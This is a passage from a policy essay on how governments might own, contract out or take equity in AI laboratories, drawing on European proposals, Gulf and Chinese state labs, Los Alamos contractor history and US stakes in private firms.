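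Lockwood replies that the US government already has such expertise. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation run large supercomputing programmes while relying heavily on contractors, and he thinks these programmes show that the state can keep its knowledge without owning every part of the system. This is a serious objection to full public ownership, but the government is a leading customer in supercomputing and a small one in frontier AI.

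### Research that companies neglect

Sitaraman and Pascal observe that companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving benefits for military veterans. Lockwood answers that such services are a small and fairly cheap layer on top of the infrastructure, so a government doesn't need its own frontier model to build them. He is probably right, because a ministry can write benefits software around a model it has bought.

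The argument is stronger for research whose results a company cannot easily keep to itself. If a laboratory discovers how to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, everyone who uses AI may gain, but the laboratory can charge for only part of that gain. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* adds that leading companies work under pressure to "release or perish", which favours near-term abilities over new lines of research. Companies do fund some of this work because customers want reliable models, so a public laboratory would add most where the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.

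Safety research is the main example. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to have its own models, which public employees and independent researchers could build and test. They also argue that if a model develops a dangerous ability, government employees who answer to the public should encounter it first, rather than corporate engineers whose incentives are mainly economic. Lockwood considers this unworkable because the state would have to compete with the largest AI companies to have anything worth testing. He thinks the state should work with industry instead.

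Britain's AI Security Institute does roughly what he recommends. Its staff test the companies' models before and after release, which costs far less than training a rival. However, what they can test depends largely on what the companies agree to show them.

### No shareholders, and publication by default

A state-owned laboratory staffed by public employees has no private shareholders who would lose money when it gives its work away. Publishing a training method helps a company's competitors, but for a public laboratory it is arguably part of the job, and it lets universities and small firms build on the method. Proposals for public laboratories therefore usually make publication the default and allow secrecy only as an exception.

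It is hard for a public laboratory to be fully open about powerful models. Once it has released a model's weights, it can't take them back, and a model that helps hospitals find flaws in their software will also help criminals attack it. A public laboratory at the frontier would therefore have to keep its most dangerous work secret, and taxpayers would see less of the projects where mistakes could do the most harm.

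Public ownership doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI project. Lockwood asks why those rules should apply only to public AI. He also points out that wealthy people influence American officials through campaign donations, so a public laboratory might still be subject to private whims.

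### Civil servants and employees of a public body

A public laboratory can employ its staff as civil servants or as employees of a publicly owned body that is a separate legal entity. Civil servants work for a ministry or agency under the government's general rules on pay, recruitment and dismissal, while a separate body may have its own rules. A minister can usually instruct civil servants directly, but has to act through a separate body's board and charter.

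The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute are civil servants. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, are also public employees, but under personnel rules written for those institutes. An institution can move quickly or slowly under either arrangement. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) praises the British institute as "a startup within government" that cut through red tape, and contrasts it with the EU's AI Office, which struggled to attract well-known leaders and technical experts.

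EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and its partner countries, gained little from having its own legal personality, because its founding regulation applies the EU's ordinary staff rules. It had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, and it blamed the shortfall on its small administrative team and the difficulty of recruiting rare specialists. A government that wants a laboratory to employ people on different terms has to write those terms into its charter.

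### A CERN for AI

Petropoulos and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, produced the more ambitious of two European designs. Von der Leyen had proposed an AI laboratory modelled on CERN, which European states run jointly. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who commented on the Petropoulos design, has argued for a wider version in which many countries and companies would pool resources in one civilian project.

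The European laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and would build large models to put its findings into practice. It would not have to match the leading companies from the start. It would spend at least a quarter of its computing and staff budget on basic research, because Petropoulos and colleagues expect funding to shift towards quick results otherwise. They suggest that the laboratory should be worth its cost even if only about one programme in ten met its goal.

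Member states would control the laboratory through a board. Each would nominate a political representative, and the board would approve nominees by a supermajority. Voting power would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms for new members and approve important decisions about building and releasing large models. The director would run daily operations and could appoint and dismiss the other senior managers.

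Petropoulos and colleagues considered scientists and industry leaders for this board but chose politicians. They reason that AI has become political and that governments would covertly influence a supposedly neutral board. Companies could advise the laboratory but not govern it.

Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's major strategic decisions, publish some of its findings, and draft a plan for adding checks as AI became more powerful. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on training and releasing models and audit compliance with the laboratory's safety rules. Neither board could block a decision of the member states, which would also appoint or approve the experts. Governments would therefore keep the residual control right, and the experts' influence would depend heavily on what they were free to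 publish.

A research programme would pass through several stages:

1. A scientist answers an open call or proposes work in a field that the laboratory has chosen.
2. During a three-month trial, the scientist refines the plan with a panel of outside experts, who then recommend whether to go ahead.
3. If the managers approve, they assign the programme to a lower or upper security tier.
4. Most lower-tier programmes pay partner universities and companies across Europe to do the research. Upper-tier programmes almost always use the laboratory's own staff at a secure site.
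5. After five to seven years, the laboratory publishes the results, licenses them or passes them to a company.

The laboratory's own employees, then, would do only part of the work. Outside teams would do the rest, an approach the proposal takes from DARPA, the US defence research agency. In-house staff would handle sensitive research and projects such as large models, where the same people need to work together for years.

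How the laboratory released a model would also depend on the model's risk. It would begin by publishing its models for anyone to use. If a model became too dangerous to publish, selected companies could obtain its weights under licence in return for funding. If a model were extremely dangerous, the laboratory would keep the weights and sell access through its own servers. It would then operate much like a commercial AI company, and Petropoulos and colleagues think its revenue might exceed the cost of its research. The member states would then have to decide how to share the surplus, and would have a financial reason to keep selling.

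The blueprint recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows for research and technology. The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, compared six existing models in a study commissioned for the blueprint. A new treaty organisation like the original CERN would take years to establish, whereas EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also include countries outside the EU, and the blueprint names Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding partners.

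A Joint Undertaking does not by itself rule out private profit. Companies can be members, and the governing board may distribute a surplus to members, although many such bodies reinvest it. Petropoulos and colleagues want private funders to share in the products and revenue. If the states want to exclude any private residual claim, they will have to write that into the founding regulation.

The laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, member states and private partners would commit most of this in advance. Licences and the rental of spare computing capacity could bring in some money later. Since AI chips last about four years, the states would soon face another large bill. Petropoulos and colleagues point to the original CERN, whose members commit for at least seven years.

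The estimate dates from 2024, and competing has become much more expensive since. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would spend as much as the whole data-centre budget in eight or nine months. The comparison is rough, because the European laboratory would own chips that it could use for years, while Anthropic rents much of its capacity and uses some of it to serve customers. Even so, the budget would no longer be enough to match one leading company.

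### The European Future AI Initiative

A much smaller project has come closer to being built. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris, with the European Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

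EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. In January 2026, *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) still gave late March as the launch date. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed world models, which predict how a physical scene will change after an action, among the initiative's early priorities. EFAI's agenda also includes world models, along with new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific discovery. The founders want EFAI to do research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors.

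According to the Lebanese news site Libnanews, the seven states plan to form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form for joint digital projects. The consortium will pool computing time from public machines and will be the shareholder of a European company that operates as a non-profit. That company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

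Under this plan, states own the laboratory but its researchers work for a company, so they need not be civil servants. Private partners contribute to the laboratory, but the announced structure gives them no shares. EFAI would therefore exclude a private residual claim more clearly than a Joint Undertaking would, at least in the laboratory itself. Its founders hope to create start-ups from some of the results but have not settled how to reconcile this with their promise of open science.

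Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, but much of it is not cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founders haven't published the share of each or the total amount of money the laboratory will receive. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole pledge to AMD, an American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German retail group. Libnanews names them only as two of the founding partners.

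Even if the private pledge were paid entirely in cash, it would come to €160 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on computing in two days of the third quarter of 2026.

The states are still studying their contribution of computing time, which may be 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The EU is offering subsidies for seven "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, so EFAI's allocation would be about a ninth of the minimum for one site. It could support a good deal of experimental research. But a large training run needs thousands of chips connected in one place, and the states have not said which machines they will provide or whether the laboratory can use many of them together.

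Several other decisions are still open. The laboratory has no director, though an advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose one. Nobody has settled the licences for its results, models and weights, which will determine what outsiders can reuse. The founders have not announced voting rules for the consortium. If each of the seven states could veto a decision, a dispute over where to place a computing site might hold up the research. The Centre for Future Generations had advised the planners of the earlier initiative to move away from consensus voting, citing the experience of previous European projects.

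EFAI would make Europe less dependent on foreign models, but not necessarily on foreign hardware. One of its founding partners is an American chip company, and the US government could restrict chip exports as it has restricted access to models. EFAI's funding after the first five years is also uncertain. In IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026), 59 European founders and scientists warned that AI projects left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget would have to wait until 2035. One of them, the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, sits on EFAI's advisory committee.

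The organisers expect operations to begin in the second quarter of 2027, so until then evidence of what a state-founded laboratory can build has to come from elsewhere.

### What state-founded laboratories have built

Switzerland has the clearest example of publication by default. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the training data, which most companies that release weights keep secret. The model covers more than 1,000 languages. Its developers compared it with other open models, and it did not match the best commercial systems of the time.

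The Swiss researchers had more than 20 million GPU hours a year for their whole programme, or about 2,300 chips in constant use. EFAI's proposed allocation is five times as large.

Abu Dhabi's government founded the Technology Innovation Institute in 2020 and recruited researchers from abroad. Its Falcon models led a widely used ranking of open models for a time in 2023, and the largest had 180 billion parameters. The institute demanded a royalty from companies that earned more than $1 million from one version of Falcon, but soon dropped the demand. A public owner may want revenue even with no private shareholders to pay. The institute's later models have mostly been much smaller, and private companies have overtaken it.

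The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had a similar early success. It is a non-profit that the city of Beijing and China's science ministry have backed since 2018. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. The comparison exaggerated its lead, because Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters for any one input. Some Wu Dao researchers later built private companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot AI. In March 2025 the US government began requiring exporters to obtain a licence before supplying the academy with American technology.

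Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020 with government backing, publishes the Intern family of models. Intern-S1, released in July 2025, has 241 billion parameters and can work with scientific material such as protein sequences and chemical formulas. Like the Swiss team, the laboratory has focused on uses where openness and scientific range matter more than commercial success.

Reliable figures on pay and budgets at the Emirati and Chinese laboratories are scarce, so it is hard to tell how much of their performance comes from public employment and how much from money, access to chips or political direction.

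### How much it matters to trail the frontier

This record gives critics reason to worry that a public laboratory will spend large sums to reproduce what companies achieved a year or two earlier. Lockwood calls a parallel effort to train frontier models "really expensive, even by government standards". He also mocks the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff", given what AI companies pay.

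The record doesn't show that public employees are worse at building models. The Swiss team used the equivalent of about 2,300 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000 when Petropoulos and colleagues published their blueprint in early 2025. A private company with the Swiss budget would have trailed as well. But if legislatures will never vote for a frontier budget, a public laboratory will fall behind however skilled its employees are.

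Petropoulos and colleagues answer that money matters less than it did. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models with fairly modest resources, and expect new training methods to give newcomers a chance to compete. However, DeepSeek is private, so its success shows only that a smaller budget can sometimes be enough. The Centre for Future Generations also estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 every year, or about twelvefold in two years.

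A public laboratory that trails the frontier can still do much of what its supporters want. Researchers who study how models work internally can learn a great deal from a year-old model if they have its weights and training data. An older model may also be good enough to translate official documents or help a tax office, and it would give the state something to fall back on if a foreign supplier withdrew. It would be a poor fallback in cyber defence, where attackers may have newer systems.

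The lag is more damaging to the safety argument. Public servants can't be the first to encounter a dangerous new ability if a company has already built a model that has it. A trailing laboratory could train people to examine the companies' models, but the government would still need the companies' consent or a law granting access. To encounter such abilities first, the state would have to fund a leading laboratory, and neither European plan has enough money for that at 2026 prices.

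## The case for an outside operator under contract

A government that wants a public laboratory but doubts its own ability to manage one can hire an outside organisation to run it. The United States has developed most of its nuclear weapons this way since 1943, when the University of California took charge of Los Alamos. Outside operators now run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The operators are universities, non-profits, and companies or partnerships formed to bid for a single laboratory.

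### How the contract works

The usual arrangement in the US is a management and operating contract. At Los Alamos, the operator works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA sets the scope of the work, reimburses the operator for approved costs, including salaries, and pays a fee that is small compared with the laboratory's budget. Under the contract NNSA signed in 2018, the fee is a fixed 1% of estimated costs plus up to 1.275% depending on performance, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

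Each year NNSA and the operator agree on goals. Officials in a field office follow the work and also draw on the operator's own system for finding and correcting problems. At the end of the year NNSA rates the operator on each goal and decides how much of the at-risk fee it has earned.

The ratings also affect how long the operator stays. The 2018 contract has a base term of five years and five one-year options, and NNSA can decide whether to grant each option year as late as 60 days before it begins. Under the previous contract, the operator could earn extra years well in advance, so NNSA risked being tied to an operator whose work had since worsened.

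A nuclear accident could bankrupt almost any operator, so under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 the Energy Department covers its contractors' liability to the public for such accidents. The department can still fine an operator for breaking nuclear safety rules, but a non-profit's fines for a year can't exceed its fee. No comparable law covers AI models. An operator would probably demand similar protection before agreeing to handle a model that can break into computer systems, and the state would then bear most of the cost of a serious mistake.

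Los Alamos is also a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a legal status for research bodies that have a long-term relationship with a government sponsor and get all or nearly all their money from it. The operator must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose the center's affairs to the sponsor. Some FFRDCs have no management and operating contract because they work from their operator's own offices rather than on a government-owned site.

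### What advocates expect from an operator

Advocates' most practical argument is that an operator can hire faster than the government and pay more, because its staff are not civil servants. It can exceed the government's pay scales as long as the sponsor accepts the salaries as a reasonable cost. But a publicly owned body can also have its own pay rules, as the Swiss federal institutes do, so a government could get some of this benefit without a contractor.

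Advocates also expect better technical advice. An expert panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs FFRDCs, concluded that the best sponsors decide what research should achieve and let the laboratory decide how to do it. A tester employed by an operator could report that an AI model is unsafe without depending on a ministry for promotion, although the operator would still depend on that ministry for its next contract.

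Under an operating contract, the state can replace managers who fail and keep the site, the equipment and most of the staff. This threat of replacement is harder to reproduce under other arrangements. To remove the managers of an equity-run laboratory, the state would need enough votes or would have to buy the company. Cost reimbursement also removes the operator's financial motive for skipping tests, as in the earlier worked example.

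### A national AI laboratory at the Commerce Department

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor an FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. Its researchers would develop ways to measure what AI models can do, help to write international standards, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, and advise on which models and chips need export controls. They would do long-term research but also respond quickly when a new model caused alarm.

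The laboratory would mostly study models that others had already trained. A small version with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence-sponsored FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Even the full version's work would therefore be closer to that of Britain's AI Security Institute than to a frontier company's.

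Commerce would choose a university or non-profit to run the laboratory under a renewable agreement of up to five years. Commerce and its standards agency would commission much of the work, and researchers could also propose topics. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small team within the standards agency, would evaluate the results and exchange staff with the laboratory. Commerce would first have to show that no existing organisation could meet its needs, publish at least three notices over 90 days and submit the plan for White House review. Recent FFRDCs have taken 12 to 18 months to set up.

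The alternative is to enlarge CAISI itself. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that this would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The two options have similar running costs, so the choice depends mainly on whether federal hiring rules would prevent CAISI from recruiting the people it needs. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they would. This creates a problem for its own plan, because the government may sponsor an FFRDC only if it has enough expertise to judge the work, and CAISI may lack that expertise if it can't hire good researchers.

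The federation also describes problems at existing FFRDCs. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also faulted agencies for renewing FFRDC contracts without enough transparency or without properly considering alternatives.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest current test of contractor-operated laboratories in AI. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) directed the energy secretary to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and equipment in one secure platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models for particular sciences and build AI agents to plan and run experiments. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to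 try to show the platform working on one of them. The whole plan depended on funding from Congress.

The laboratories have taken on different parts of the work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory helps lead a network of four laboratories that combines robotics and AI for biology experiments. Oak Ridge leads nine projects and contributes to 32 more, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. Its researchers connected their Frontier supercomputer to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates and improves code. One of them, Oscar Hernandez, said that tasks that might have taken months or years now took days, although experts still had to check the code. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration will concentrate on classified AI.

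By October 2026 there were 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 larger awards totaling $159 million. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads one to build a shared AI system for running particle accelerators, and Fermilab leads another to design chips for extreme conditions. Universities and a fusion company lead many of the others. Research teams usually keep the rights to their inventions and let the government use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

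Money is the main constraint. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But by late November 2026, Congress had not approved the Genesis Mission's budget for the fiscal year that began in October. Both chambers had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work in the department, which is what Anthropic spent on computing in just over four days in the third quarter. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said that reports of his office diverting other research funds to Genesis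 were wrong.

Genesis is good evidence that outside operators can run very large computers and organise research across many sites, but weak evidence that they could build a frontier model, because the laboratories rely on companies for much of their general-purpose AI. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes this reliance as deliberate policy, since the US government has formally encouraged the laboratories to work with frontier AI companies.

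### Los Alamos under three operators

Los Alamos has changed operator twice, both times after serious safety problems. The University of California ran it for more than 60 years, and in its last years earned a fee of less than $10 million a year. In 2004 it halted work across the laboratory after a laser partly blinded a student and staff mishandled classified information. GAO counted 16 accidents from fiscal years 2003 to 2005 that were serious enough to investigate. The Energy Department blamed poor management and opened the contract to competition.

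The winner was Los Alamos National Security, a for-profit partnership between the University of California, the engineering company Bechtel and two other firms. It took over in 2006, and its record was at least as bad. In 2013 managers stopped work in the main plutonium building after a series of safety violations, including one in which workers put plutonium rods dangerously close together. The building had more than 400 safety evaluations for preventing an accidental chain reaction, and outside reviewers found that about 300 of them did not meet the rules. The shutdown lasted more than three years.

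In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at an underground disposal site in New Mexico because workers had packed it with the wrong absorbent. The site closed for nearly three years, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars. NNSA cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year to $6.25 million from a possible $63.4 million (Associated Press, 2014). *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds that officials had found a "First Degree" performance failure. The operator failed to earn a contract extension for four years in a row, so NNSA let the contract expire in 2018, when it could have run until 2026.

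The threat of replacement was real, but almost five years passed between the burst drum and the arrival of a new operator. An AI laboratory could train several generations of models in that time.

The new operator was Triad, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit that helps run several national laboratories. NNSA also changed the fee and the length of the contract.

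| | Los Alamos National Security (2006–2018) | Triad (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 2% of costs | 1% of costs |
| Fee that depends on performance | Up to 0.5% | Up to 1.275% |
| First term | 7 years | 5 years |
| Possible extension | Up to 13 years, which the operator could earn in advance | Up to 5 years, one at a time, if NNSA chooses |

GAO took these fee rates from NNSA's estimate of what the change would save. They can't fully describe the earlier operator's fees, because the 2014 cut was far larger than the performance-based share in the table.

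NNSA expected the lower fees to save $76.1 million over ten years, or about 0.3% of the contract's cost. GAO estimated that NNSA had saved $35.1 million in the first three years. Running the competition and changing operators had cost about $14.8 million, according to GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report* (2019). A government shouldn't expect to save much money by replacing an operator paid mainly by reimbursing its costs, since the fee is the only part of the payment that competition directly reduces.

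Safety improved in some ways. By 2022 Triad had nearly cleared the backlog of faulty safety evaluations, and managers had begun to report incidents in which they were at fault. But workers still ignored procedures, which caused a flood in a plutonium vault. In 2021 metal shards caught fire in a waste drum, and officials found that Triad had not considered some of the possible chemical reactions, the same kind of gap that the 2014 accident had exposed.

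NNSA gave Triad between 66.3% and 88% of its performance fee in the first three years. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the figure for fiscal year 2025 as 89%. Triad had helped bring a new type of bomb into production a year early and had met its targets for plutonium cores. It had also overspent on construction projects, and staff in the plutonium building were still breaking operating rules.

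These results don't show that a non-profit runs a laboratory better than a company does. The University of California was part of all three operators, and most of the workforce stayed through each change. The laboratory's budget request more than doubled between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, so Triad had more money for repairs and staff, but also more dangerous work to manage. Most of the ratings come from NNSA, which chose Triad and so has some interest in the choice looking sound.

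### Two laboratories that Britain took back

Britain has ended two such arrangements by taking the laboratories into public ownership. Private companies began running the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and makes the country's nuclear warheads, in 1993. A consortium took over in 2000, led in its later years by Lockheed Martin, with Serco and Jacobs as partners. The Ministry of Defence took control in mid-2021, when the contract still had several years left. Serco had expected its 24.5% share to earn about £17 million in 2020, which implies roughly £70 million for all three companies.

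The ministry said direct ownership would simplify its relationship with the establishment and make it easier to change the programme. There had also been expensive delays, including one to a new building for assembling warheads. The National Audit Office reported in January 2020 that the building would cost about £1.8 billion instead of £734 million and open more than six years late. The auditors criticised the ministry as well as its contractors, partly because construction had begun before the design was mature. The contract had also left most of the financial risk with the state. Public ownership may help with that problem, but it won't help if the ministry starts building too soon.

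Serco operated the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, from 1995 until the end of 2014. In 2012 the government announced that it would not extend the contract because it wanted closer ties with universities and more fundamental research. It then took ownership of the operating company and brought in the universities of Strathclyde and Surrey as partners. Because the contract was about to expire, the government could change the laboratory's purpose without buying out the operator.

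Under a separate contract, a private company agreed to build and maintain the laboratory's new buildings for fixed payments, but some rooms could not meet strict limits on conditions such as temperature. The government ended that contract in 2004 and paid £75 million for the buildings, and the National Audit Office later put the private companies' losses at more than £100 million. The state could make the companies bear these losses because it was easy to check whether a room met the specification. It would be much harder to check, and therefore to enforce, an AI operator's promise that its models were safe.

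In both cases the state took over the company that employed the scientists, so most of them kept their jobs and nobody had to move the equipment. Staff at the two laboratories became public employees almost overnight. That ease of exit is a strong argument for the contract model, although neither case allows a clean comparison of results before and after the takeover.

### What a fee can reward

A performance fee works best when the result is easy to see and the operator controls it. In fiscal year 2025 NNSA tied almost $10 million of Triad's fee to nuclear weapons work, where the agency could check whether a component had arrived on time. It tied about $4.3 million to a category that includes safety documents, waste and compliance with environmental rules. Triad earned 85% of that amount, so its shortcomings there cost it about $640,000, while the laboratory it runs spends billions of dollars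 a year.

Severe penalties are rare. GAO found that Energy Department contractors received a median of 94% of the available performance fees between fiscal years 2006 and 2016. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* mentions only three cases where contractors earned less than half, two of them connected to the closure of the waste site. Even then, the $57 million that Los Alamos National Security lost in 2014 was well below the cost of the accident. A larger fee would allow larger penalties, but it would also give the operator more reason to hide its mistakes.

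NNSA officials understand the multitask problem, in which people neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. They told GAO they had described Triad's safety goals in general terms so that Triad would not concentrate on a few areas and ignore the rest. But vague goals leave more to the judgement of the officials who rate Triad's performance.

Los Alamos also shows how reporting rules can discourage reporting. Under an old policy, staff had to complete so many extra steps for any problem they labelled as medium or high risk that they rarely used those labels. Triad removed some of the steps. An AI laboratory that lost part of its fee for every dangerous behaviour its testers reported would have the same difficulty, since the easiest way to keep its fee would be to report less.

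The state could reasonably tie an AI operator's fee to keeping the computers running, passing security inspections and giving outside testers access promptly. It could not easily use the fee to reward a decision to stop a promising training run, because nobody would know what the finished model might have done. For decisions like that, the state has to rely on the operator's character and on its own right to intervene. A university or non-profit may care more about its reputation than about a fee of 1% or 2%, which is some reason to prefer one.

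### How many organisations could bid

The threat of replacement also works only if another organization is willing to take over the contract. NNSA received four proposals for Los Alamos in 2018, but many contracts attract less interest. According to Exchange Monitor, about half of the Energy Department's spending on management and operation in fiscal year 2015 went to contracts that the department had awarded without competition or after receiving only one offer.

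A poor record doesn't necessarily remove a company from this small group. A bidder linked to Bechtel won the contract to run the waste site that had closed because of the Los Alamos drum, and a losing team argued that Bechtel's part in Los Alamos National Security should have counted against the winning bid. Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 44* reported that GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, rejected the argument. The official warning that the losing team cited didn't name Bechtel or find the partnership responsible for the accident.

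A frontier AI laboratory would probably have fewer credible bidders than a nuclear one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the most relevant experience, but each would be running a public competitor to its own products, and FFRDC rules forbid conflicts of interest. They would also have little financial reason to bid. At Triad's rates, a laboratory that spent $20 billion a year would pay its operator at most $455 million, less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

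That fee would be very attractive to a university or a non-profit such as Battelle. These organisations know how to run secure government sites, but none has trained a frontier model, so they would have to recruit people who could. They might partner with an AI company, which would bring back the conflict of interest in a weaker form.

Replacing the operator could also drive away the staff. For most of 2019, resignations at Los Alamos ran above the level that Triad considers acceptable, and Triad attributed this partly to the change of contractor. AI researchers have many more potential employers than plutonium specialists do, and some would leave as soon as the contract was in doubt. The state would keep the chips and the weights but might lose the people who knew how to improve them.

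The government can strengthen its position by being ready to run the laboratory itself, as Britain was. To do that it needs officials who understand the work well enough to take over, but governments often hire an operator because they lack such officials.

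## The case for private managers who hold equity

An outside operator that is paid a fee of 1% or 2% of its costs gains very little when its laboratory builds a better model, and loses very little when the work takes a year too long. Managers who hold equity in the laboratory have a stronger interest in the result.

The leading AI companies, most of which have no state owner, pay their managers and researchers partly in shares. Their success is the best evidence for paying in equity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because no government has spent as much on a public alternative.

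### What shares are meant to achieve

Shares let a young company offer researchers a fortune without having the cash. They also give people a reason to found a laboratory, since a founder who starts one inside a ministry will never own any of it. OpenAI's share awards to staff came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The US National Science Foundation spends that much on all its research in about three and a half months.

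Shares also reward speed and thrift. In the model of Hart and colleagues, a private owner keeps whatever he saves and needs nobody's permission to change how he works. A manager with shares in an AI laboratory has a reason to stop a disappointing training run early and give the chips to another team, while a salaried manager may find it safer to finish what the ministry approved. A thrifty laboratory can still spend heavily. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, excluding share awards, but its investors bear that loss and want to know what the money bought.

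Private investors will also put up more money than any legislature has offered. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and another $15 billion in November. The March round was about three times the three-year budget proposed for a European "CERN for AI". If the state shuts these investors out, it has to borrow or tax to replace their money.

The last argument is that shares give the public a direct return if a company becomes enormously valuable, which grants do not. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, adds that companies may welcome a small public stake. They are asking people to trust them with schools, courts and national security, and a stake would let them say that citizens share in the profits. It might also cost them less than tough regulation would, which Kalash considers both an attraction and a danger of the idea.

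### What each instrument gives the state

Most instruments give the state either a share of the gains or a say in decisions, and much less of the other.

| Instrument | Share of the gains | Say in decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | The same as other shares | None | Proposals for AI companies |
| Voting shares with board seats | The same as other shares | Votes, and directors who take part in major decisions | Sanders's bill on AI companies |
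| Convertible preferred shares | Priority over ordinary shares, with a right to exchange them for ordinary shares | Usually limited until the exchange | MP Materials (rare-earth magnets) |
| Warrant | Any rise in the share price above an agreed level | None until the state uses it | Lithium Americas (lithium mining) |
| Golden share | Little or none | A veto over named decisions | U.S. Steel |
| Profit cap | Whatever exceeds the investors' limit, if the state is the beneficiary | None | OpenAI until 2025, for the benefit of a non-profit |

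A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $20 and the shares rise to $50, the state can buy them for $20 and gain $30 on each. If they fall to $10, it can decline to buy and lose nothing. The US Energy Department obtained warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas in return for letting the company delay its loan payments, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

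Warrants can also work as a deterrent. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that the US government may buy another 5% of Intel if the company gives up majority control of its chip factories. The agreed price is $20 a share, about a fifth of the market price in October 2026, so selling the factories would cost Intel's other shareholders a lot of money. A state could hold a similar warrant in an AI company and exercise it if the company moved its model weights abroad or dropped an agreed safety test.

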